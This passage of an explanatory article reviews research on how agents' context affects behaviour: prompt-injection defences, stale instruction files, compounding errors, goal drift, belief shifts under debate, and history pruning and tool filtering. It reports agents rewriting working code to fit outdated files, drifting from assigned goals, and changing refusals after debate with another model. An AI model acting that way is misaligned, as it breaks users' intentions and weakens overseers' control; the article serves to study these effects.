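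They also tried six defences against prompt injection. All six made agents obey fewer distractors, but most also suppressed cues. One cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate of obeying distractors from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 36% to 1%. Task Shield cut the rate to 7% with little loss of successful work, but it did not do as well on the two other models. It uses the agent's own model to judge what is relevant, so it works only if that model judges well.

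### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Developers want agents to follow some of the instructions they find. More than 60,000 public code repositories include a file such as AGENTS.md, which contains a description of the project and instructions for agents working on it. The harness usually loads the whole file, whether or not it is relevant to the current task.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had added such a file, and used another 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software problems. Four coding agents attempted the tasks without a file and with one written by a language model. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files.

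Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer, with model-written files raising it by 20–23% and developers' files by up to 19%.

Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, so they were not ignoring the files. With instruction files, they also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the added cost. Project overviews were the least useful part, because agents that had one took just as many steps to reach the files they needed to change. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for and reread instruction files that were already in its context.

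*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But Khatri calculated that, with only 17 tasks, his study would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists other evaluations with mixed results, including some in which context files improved success or shortened the work.

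Khatri's most useful observation may come from a project whose file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri found this after the fact in five tasks, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the advice of Gloaguen and colleagues to include only instructions that an agent could not get from the rest of the repository. Both studies judged the code by whether it passed tests, but a file could still be worth having if it makes an agent follow a team's style.

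Instruction files do more damage when they are out of date. Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify "print" for reporting messages while the code used "logging". The agents then had to add a feature.

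The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 broke the project's original tests. These results show Breunig's context clash in current models.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the model receives the two sources. The harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Developers train models to prioritise instructions, partly to protect them from prompt injection. Xu and Wu therefore added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report any inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

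The agents could choose correctly with the outdated file still in the context, as long as they knew which source took precedence. But the sentence is right only when the file is older than the code. If a team has recorded a new convention in the file but has not yet changed the code, an agent following the sentence would keep using the old convention. Xu and Wu did not test that case.

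## How does an agent's own history change its behaviour?

Even if a harness kept out every distractor, an agent's context would still fill up with the agent's own output. A language model is trained to continue text in a likely way, and a text with several mistakes is likely to contain more. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few worked examples. The model treats earlier text as evidence about what comes next, whether an engineer wrote it as an example or the agent produced it by mistake.

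Tone, assumptions and commitments carry forward in the same way. If the calendar agent describes the dentist appointment as urgent at step 2, every later context contains that word, with no sign that it was a guess.

### The tea that did not exist

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's long search for tea in Pokémon Red, which shows how hard such an error can be to remove. The guard in the original game takes lemonade, as Breunig recalls, but the model had probably learned in training about the remake, where he takes tea.

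The agent's context included its goals and a summary of its Pokémon game so far. False information could enter both, and correcting one copy would have left the other in place. Google reports that such errors often took a very long time to undo and could lead to strange plans. In one such plan, instead of trying to walk out, the agent let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would move it to the nearest Pokémon Center, which cost it half its money.

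One playthrough is not enough to separate the effect of the false notes from that of a very long context. A fresh context might not have helped for long, because a model that learned about the tea in training could make the same mistake again.

### Do past errors cause new ones?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that separates the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of context length. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

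If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 98% only about 34. This assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

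To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. This drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), were nearly perfect in this task. But even these models became less accurate when the history contained more errors.

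Qwen3's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. They also suggest that the models worked on each turn more independently because the harness removed their earlier reasoning. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this task needs nothing from the past except the latest total.

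Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. They identified these cases by hand, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach.

Reasoning models are less secure on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them difficult problems, either alone or after one or two wrong solutions that the model had to check first. These are average scores across their four sets of competition mathematics:

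| Model | Problem alone | After one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each, so the small losses of the top two models may be due to chance. For most of the models, the wrong solutions also came from other models. But Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose when they instead had it make independent attempts in fresh contexts and used the most common answer.

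Cheng and colleagues tested models on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. When the models had seen a wrong solution, the structure of their new calculations resembled it more closely than when they started from scratch. A wrong solution also makes the input longer, but length cannot explain this resemblance. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the tests.

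### Guesses that harden

An agent can also stick to a guess that was reasonable when it made it. For example, a user might ask how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model might answer three hours. If the user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the right answer becomes five hours, but the model may stay with three because the context already contains a complete solution with that answer.

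In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) built 600 conversations from complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. A simulated user revealed one piece of the instruction at a time. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Splitting the instruction therefore lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading it over several turns.

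Each conversation was run ten times. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often filled in missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Length is an unlikely cause, because splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to produce the effect in a smaller test with two models.

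The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model keeping a running total can treat each turn as a small new sum, but a model writing a program over several messages has to combine them all, including those that contain its own assumptions. Laban and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave longer answers, and that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

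Restating the user's requirements in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same requirements in a fresh context. The model had all the information in both cases, so the 14-point gap came from the earlier conversation still in its context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new conversation.

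### Does an agent keep its goal?

In the snowball example, the user changes what the agent knows, but in a longer task the agent's goal may also have to change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with an agent that managed a simulated stock portfolio. Its main goal was to reduce the portfolio's emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They measured the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its main goal, and defined goal drift as the share in an undisturbed run minus the share in the test run. For example, if the share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the drift was 0.2.

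GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps. Several agents bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, so drift through inaction was usually greater than drift in purchases.

Arike and colleagues then tested length and content separately. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instructions could not explain most of the drift. They also kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past outputs with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the more the agents drifted, which is consistent with agents copying the pattern in their context. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the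 correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

Copying can also keep an agent working towards its goal. When the goal stayed the same and the instructions were firm, the agents mostly resisted emails and news articles that favoured a different goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that the agents did so by repeating their own earlier choices.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure from such messages, these models showed almost no drift in 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps in which the older model had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 recovered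 consistently in all the stock-trading tests.

The same models had stayed on task for 30 steps when they started with a fresh context, so length by itself probably didn't cause the drift. But the history in this takeover test came from a single GPT-4o mini run, and the results varied with the task. When the agents had to prioritise emergency room patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after a similar takeover.

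A model's own history can have the same effect as an inherited one. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

### Do beliefs and refusals stay stable?

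Context can also shift views that a chatbot was never given as goals, such as those on gun control or moral dilemmas. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The two models' actions, judged by their choice of tools, changed in about 40% of cases.

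Reading without debate had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and GPT-5 did so on 13.5%. Both models changed less when they did their own web research, perhaps because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries.

For conservative texts, the shift grew as the models read more, but a longer text also contains more arguments. Geng and colleagues therefore removed the sentences most relevant to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shift, which they take as evidence that a text's general framing matters more than particular facts. Their results for Grok 4 complicate this interpretation. On selected topics, 50 relevant sentences from the conservative texts, shown on their own, produced the same 90% shift as the full texts, so a long context was evidently not necessary.

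Geng and colleagues did not test how long the changes last. A model stores nothing between calls, so it should return to its original answers in a fresh context, unless the harness carries over notes from the earlier conversation.

There is less evidence on refusals. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model agreed to help and the other refused, then had the two debate. They combined the results with those for moral dilemmas, so it is unclear how often a refusal turned into help. Claude Sonnet 4 often kept refusing and tended to convince the other model that a request might be harmful, so some changes were from helping to refusing. In tests by Lee and colleagues, random documents also made Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often, so extra context does not always weaken a model's safety training.

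The goal drift experiments are only indirect evidence about safety, because following instructions is not the same as behaving safely. In the emergency room task, the agent was told to put insured patients first and then pressured to treat the sickest first, so an agent that drifted was arguably behaving better. A direct test would be to give an agent the same harmful request at the start of its ordinary work and again after several hundred steps, then compare the refusals. The test would also need a control that replaces the work with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of the work from the effect of length.

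### Should failed attempts stay in view?

The evidence so far seems to favour deleting an agent's failures from its context. But an agent that cannot see its failed attempts may repeat them.

In very small models, showing the model its earlier failure seems to do more harm than good. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that a failed tool request in the context made the same request more likely, even when a message marked it as failed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small programming models that were shown their failed program with models that started again from scratch. Including the failed program lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points, while a similar amount of code from solved tasks did not lower them, so the harm came from the content and not the length. The disadvantage disappeared in the largest model, which had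 7 billion parameters.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Writing a move into the history seems to pull its probability towards a fixed level, so a move the model would rarely have chosen becomes more likely and one it strongly favoured becomes less likely. An agent's real failures are mostly moves it favoured. In games, keeping these failures in the history reduced repetition compared with deleting them, although much of it remained.

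Deleting the history also has drawbacks. *AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max on picture puzzles, removing their earlier reasoning but keeping the puzzle and the evidence against their answer. The models stuck with a wrong answer 32 and 39 percentage points less often, but found the right one only slightly more often. Some correct answers also became wrong.

The choice matters more when a mistake has changed something outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had agents look up values and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from the same grid, but with different versions of the history.

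| What the history contained | Correct values in the next unfinished squares |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and an uninformative note | 51% |
| The error and a note giving the correct value | 66% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had entered it | 44% |

The two notes were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference between them. The last version looked clean, but the wrong value was still in the grid, and the models did worse than when the original error was visible. This may be partly because they did not return to a square that seemed finished, but more of the loss came from other squares.

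This is weaker support for keeping failures than it appears, because the helpful note contained the answer. In a separate test, a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect. The case against falsely clean histories is stronger, and Pakhomov and colleagues found similar harm in a simulation of everyday apps. When a database change had not taken effect, a false success message lowered the share of tasks completed to 28%, compared with 45% after a failure message.

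False reports of failure also caused errors. In tasks where Claude Sonnet 5 had already added an entry to a database, it added the entry again in 51% of runs when a message falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when the message correctly reported success. A calendar agent could similarly book the same appointment twice.

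## How much of its past work should an agent keep in view?

If a harness keeps the whole history, the agent rereads its mistakes and outdated results along with its useful findings. If the harness deletes too much, the agent may forget what it has already done. Developers have four main ways of shortening the history, and many agents combine them.

Pruning removes whole tool pairs, each a tool call and its response. The harness deletes the oldest pairs until a fixed number remain.

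Response clearing keeps the tool calls but replaces old responses with a short placeholder. The agent can still see which files it opened and can open them again.

In compaction, the harness has a model summarise the context once it reaches a set size. The next context starts with the summary in place of the history. Compaction also shortens the agent's reasoning and the user's messages, but it takes an extra model call, and the summary may omit something important, even an instruction.

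With note-keeping, the agent writes its findings to files outside the context and opens those files when it needs them. The notes outlast the session, but they contain only what the agent chose to write down.

In *Context engineering*, Isabella He of Anthropic (2026) tried these methods on an agent that had to read and compare eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. With the full history, the context reached 335,000 tokens, 96% of which came from the documents. Compaction kept it to 169,000 and response clearing to 173,000. The compaction summary, at 2,783 tokens, contained all three of the main facts checked but none of three figures from the documents' appendices. In a follow-up session, an agent with notes on four of the documents read only the other four. These were single runs that measured the size of the context and did not assess the quality of the finished comparison.

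The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes problems with two common rules. If the harness waits until the context is almost full, the agent works with stale material in view for many steps. Compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and erase details the agent is still using.

### Fewer tokens can cost more

Suppose an agent receives 30 tool responses of 2,000 tokens each. If it rereads all of them at every step, the model processes

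2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens

If the harness keeps only the last five, the total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + 25 × 10,000 = 280,000 tokens

This cuts reading by 70%, but it can cost more, because each deletion breaks the prompt cache and the provider has to process the remaining 10,000 tokens again. At the prices used earlier for the 50-step task ($8 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones), the costs would be as follows, excluding the fixed opening and any charge for writing to the cache.

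| What the harness does | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 930,000 | $0.65 |
| Prunes to the last five responses at every step | 280,000 | $2.08 |
| Lets 15 responses build up, then prunes to the last five | 512,000 | $0.70 |

At these prices, processing 10,000 new tokens costs as much as rereading 400,000 from the cache, so pruning at every step would save money only on very long tasks. A smaller discount for cached tokens would narrow the gap.

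*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. It compared four ways of shortening the history on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Dropping the oldest steps as new ones arrived cost 7% more than keeping the full history for one model and 9% more for another. The other three methods cut costs by 17–23%. Anthropic's response clearing lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to remove at a time, so that each clearing removes enough to justify breaking the cache.

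### Fifty hotel bills

Pruning may still be worthwhile if it makes the agent more accurate. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *Less Context, Better Agents*, using GPT-5 and the company's accounting software. In each of 50 tasks, the agent had to split a hotel bill into 4 to 23 lines, choose a category for each, and enter the amounts until $0.00 remained. Each tool response contained a snapshot of the form, often with thousands of tokens of technical detail.

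GPT-5 tended to stop and ask questions, and completed only 8.0% of the tasks on its own. Lodha and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 play the user and answer its questions. They kept this setup while varying what GPT-5 could see, and averaged the results over five runs.

| What GPT-5 could see | Bills fully itemised | Tokens | Hours for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,480,996 | 14.56 |
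| Last five tool pairs | 79.0% | 535,274 | 5.39 |
| Last five tool pairs and a summary | 91.6% | 553,374 | 5.79 |

The gain from the summary is clearer than the gain from pruning alone, because the success rate varied less between runs. The standard deviation was 1.7 points with the summary and 8.2 points with pruning alone.

Lodha and colleagues describe the token counts as totals for all 50 tasks, but that would leave about 50 tokens of output per task, too few to fill in an eight-line form. The counts are more likely averages per task, which would not affect the comparison. Some results may also be missing, because five complete runs of 50 tasks would give an average that is a multiple of 0.4%, and neither 71.0% nor 79.0% is.

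### The algorithm by hand

The pruning algorithm has two settings: N, the number of tool pairs to keep, and W, the amount of removed material to summarise. In the best version above, N was 5 and W was 3. With a history of eight tool pairs, the published pseudocode works like this:

1. The harness counts eight responses and subtracts five, so it has to remove three pairs.
2. It goes through the history from the start. When it reaches response 1, it moves that response to a list of removed messages, followed by call 1. It does the same with pairs 2 and 3.
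3. The list now reads: response 1, call 1, response 2, call 2, response 3, call 3. The harness takes the last three messages and asks a model to summarise them.
4. It puts the summary where pair 1 used to be. The new context contains the user's request, the summary, and pairs 4 to 8.

The summary therefore covers call 2, response 3 and call 3, but leaves out pair 1 and the result of call 2. However, Lodha and colleagues write in their description of the experiment that the summary covers the last three interactions before the cut, which would be all of pairs 1, 2 and 3. Their sample summary lists four actions, including opening the report and adding a line for the room, so the program they ran probably summarised more than three messages.

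Neither version gives the agent a record of the whole task. The pseudocode starts from the full history each time, so once there are nine pairs, a summary of three interactions would cover pairs 2 to 4, and the agent would no longer see pair 1.

Lodha and colleagues also varied both settings.

| Tool pairs kept | W | Bills fully itemised | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No summary | 74.0% | 425 |
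| 5 | No summary | 79.0% | 535 |
| 10 | No summary | 80.0% | 820 |
| All | No summary | 71.0% | 1,481 |
| 5 | 1 | 86.4% | 540 |
| 5 | 3 | 91.6% | 553 |
| 5 | 5 | 92.0% | 575 |
| 5 | Everything removed | 92.0% | 615 |

They conclude that five pairs and a W of 3 offer the best balance, but the table doesn't show why the summary works. The agent completed 91.6% of the bills with the last five pairs and a summary of the three before them, and 80.0% with ten full pairs. If the description is accurate, the ten pairs already contained everything in the summary, so a short list of completed actions may be easier to use than several more snapshots of a form. Alternatively, the program may have kept its earlier summaries, which would have built up into a log of the whole task.

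### Why recent steps were nearly enough

Lodha and colleagues sorted the failures from all five runs by cause.

| Cause of failure | Full history | Last five pairs | Last five and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on an outdated form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Stopped too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Duplicated or skipped a repeated item | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Chose the wrong category | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Used a tool or form wrongly | 6 | 5 | 2 |
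| Left a small difference in the total | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 73 | 53 | 21 |

The task suits pruning because the software saves the agent's work. A current snapshot of the form shows the lines entered so far and the amount still to allocate. The bill is in the user's request, which the harness never removes. Together they contain almost everything the agent needs to choose its next action, while each older snapshot shows an outdated balance. In one run with the full history, the agent went back to the first snapshot and entered a $180 room charge a second time.

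Even here, five pairs were sometimes too few. Some responses confirmed that a line had been added but didn't give the new balance. In one example, the last response with a balance dropped out of the window, and the agent submitted the form with $195 still to allocate.

Pruning and summaries also helped with simpler bills for travel, meals and gifts. In a replication that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not need a simulated user, the success rate rose from 88.0% with the full history to 92.0% with pruning and 94.5% with both pruning and a summary. On 50 tasks, pruning gained only about two bills, and adding a summary gained about one more. Pruning cut token use by 39%, but the running time rose from 6.2 hours to 10.7. Lodha and colleagues do not explain the increase, though lost caching may be part of the reason.

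### When older steps still matter

Keeping only recent history works less well when the agent needs an earlier fact that later screens won't show. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across nine simulated apps. Keeping only the latest interactions lowered the agent's success rate from 56.0% to 45.8%. It did slightly better on easy tasks than with the full history, but on hard tasks success fell from 39.7% to 15.9%. The average number of steps rose from 16 to 28. The full contexts peaked at only about 10,000 tokens on average, so there was less clutter to remove than in the expense tasks.

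A general instruction to summarise the history did no better, with a success rate of 43.5%. Kang and colleagues therefore developed a way to learn what a summary should contain:

1. Run the agent on a set of training tasks, with and without compression.
2. Pick out the tasks that it completed with the full history but failed with the compressed one.
3. Give a language model both versions of the context and ask what the compression lost.
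4. Have the model rewrite the summarising instructions to preserve that kind of information.
5. Look at tasks that succeeded with compression, ask which information the agent used, and shorten the instructions accordingly.

The method changes only the instructions, so it works with models whose weights are not public. On AppWorld, it restored GPT-4.1's average to 56.5% while reducing the largest context by 26%. But success on hard tasks was still only 30.2%, more than nine points below the result with the full history. Better results on easy and medium tasks offset this in the average. The fifth step also lowered accuracy on tests of office work and question answering, where the shorter summaries probably omitted small facts that the agent needed.

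Compression can help a weak agent more than a strong one. A learned compressor raised the small model Qwen3-14B's score on AppWorld from 25.6% to 33.9%. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a separate context manager for each of four agents. The managers kept about 7,000 tokens for GLM, one of the stronger agents, and 1,900 for DeepSeek, a weaker one. Other methods train the agent itself. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), ReSum and SUPO train agents to work from compressed histories, and ACM trains them to edit their own context and retrieve what they removed.

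### Should a coding agent summarise old results or hide them?

Coding agents can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, so they may not need summaries of old results. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains tested this in *The Complexity Trap* (2025). In a preliminary experiment, tool responses made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step.

They compared compaction with a form of response clearing they call observation masking. Masking replaced all but the ten latest responses with placeholders and kept all the agent's reasoning and actions. Compaction summarised 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved and the average cost per problem.

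| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

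Masking did about as well as summaries in four of the five comparisons, and better in the fifth. Lindenbauer and colleagues emphasise that both methods save money without a significant loss of performance. In the last row, however, agents solved significantly fewer problems with either method than with the full history.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. Writing the summaries increased the cost by up to 7%. A combination that masked old responses first and summarised only very long runs was cheaper than either method alone, but the test covered only 50 problems.

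The right number of responses to keep depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but badly hurt performance in another harness, OpenHands, until the researchers raised the number to 58. They think ten steps contain less useful material in OpenHands because it keeps failed attempts in the history.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar result with the newer models Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the four methods they tested scored within 2.6 points of one another for each model. Their own method, CliffCompaction, waits until the context is full, then deletes long responses and shortens the agent's calls and reasoning without rewording them. At the next compaction it discards the earlier excerpts, which avoids summarizing summaries but loses anything the agent has not repeated since.

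The choice mattered more on a much longer task, in which Kimi K2.7 spent up to 400 steps making programs for graphics chips run faster. Dropping the oldest steps produced programs 2.86 times as fast as the standard version, at $21.52 per problem. Summaries produced programs 3.47 times as fast as the standard version for $8.10, and CliffCompaction 3.58 times as fast for $8.32. Without compaction, nearly every run filled the context window before reaching 200 steps.

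### What if the agent has more to read?

In these experiments, the context grew because the agent kept working. It can also grow because there is more data to look through. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this by taking 15 office-style tasks and enlarging the data around them without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent has to list a student's final exams in a spreadsheet, using course pages and emails. A program can generate more courses, announcements and irrelevant messages, and add exceptions such as courses without an exam.

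Zeng and colleagues measured the size of each environment by running scripts that collected everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens. They used seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of each task at every size.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
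| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Longer contexts are only part of the explanation, because a larger environment also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Most agents also stopped making tool calls beyond 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read. One agent read the first 100 products in a shop's catalogue, found no match, and finished without checking the rest.

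Zeng and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy in the 128,000-token environments.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool responses | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Removing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Telling the model how much context it has left | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
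| Notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With 75 tasks, one extra success adds 1.3 points, so many of the small differences could be due to chance. Clearing and compaction also had little opportunity to help Gemini and GPT-5.2, because they took effect only at 200,000 tokens and the two models' runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens without them.

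Notes and information about the remaining context space helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek, perhaps because an agent has to use them well to benefit. Calling tools from code helped all three, and it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature. Still, the best method for each model recovered only between a fifth and a third of the accuracy lost relative to the 8,000-token environments.

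With this method, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, processes their responses and returns only the result. For the shop's catalogue, the program can read every page and return just the matching products. The rest of the catalogue never enters the context, so the harness doesn't need to prune it, and the agent is less likely to stop after the first 100 products.

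## Which tools should an agent see at each stage of a task?

A harness usually describes every tool to the model at every step, and the descriptions take up context before the agent has done anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to five workplace services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens to describe. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens.

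Unlike the history, the tool menu also determines what the agent can do. An agent that can delete files may delete one by mistake. A shorter menu could therefore make an agent safer as well as cheaper to run, as long as the menu still includes the right tool.

### Relevant, runnable and needed next

Suppose a user asks an agent to "move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". Tools for searching, reading, creating, updating and deleting events are all relevant, because they all concern calendars. A tool is runnable if the agent already has the inputs it requires. The update tool is not runnable yet, because it requires the event's ID, which the agent doesn't have. The create tool may well be runnable, because the request supplies a description and a time, but using it would leave the user with two appointments. The agent's next step needs only the search tool, which finds the event and returns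 its ID.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, turned these distinctions into a method called Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, published in June 2026. Each tool has a short contract that lists the facts it requires, R, and the facts it produces, E. If s is the set of facts known so far, a tool is runnable when s contains everything in R. Running it changes the set to

s′ = s ∪ E

The task is complete when s contains every fact in the goal. The idea comes from classical planning, where a program such as STRIPS (1971) searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal.

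For the dentist request, the harness works as follows:

1. It starts with three known facts (the date, a description of the event and the new time) and the goal "event updated".
2. It finds the tools that are runnable now and works out which facts each would add. It repeats this from each new set of facts, checking shorter sequences before longer ones, until a sequence reaches the goal.
3. The shortest such sequence is to search for the event, which produces its ID, and then update it.
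4. The harness shows the model only the search tool. The model fills in the inputs, and the harness runs the search.
5. The event's ID is now a known fact, so the harness repeats the calculation and shows only the update tool.

The model never sees the tools for creating or deleting events.

### A test with 100 tools

Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. They wrote 100 tools, including near-duplicates, risky tools such as one for deleting files, and tools from unrelated fields such as finance. The tools returned fixed, invented responses instead of contacting real services. Four models attempted every task with six kinds of tool menu.

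| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Average number shown | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
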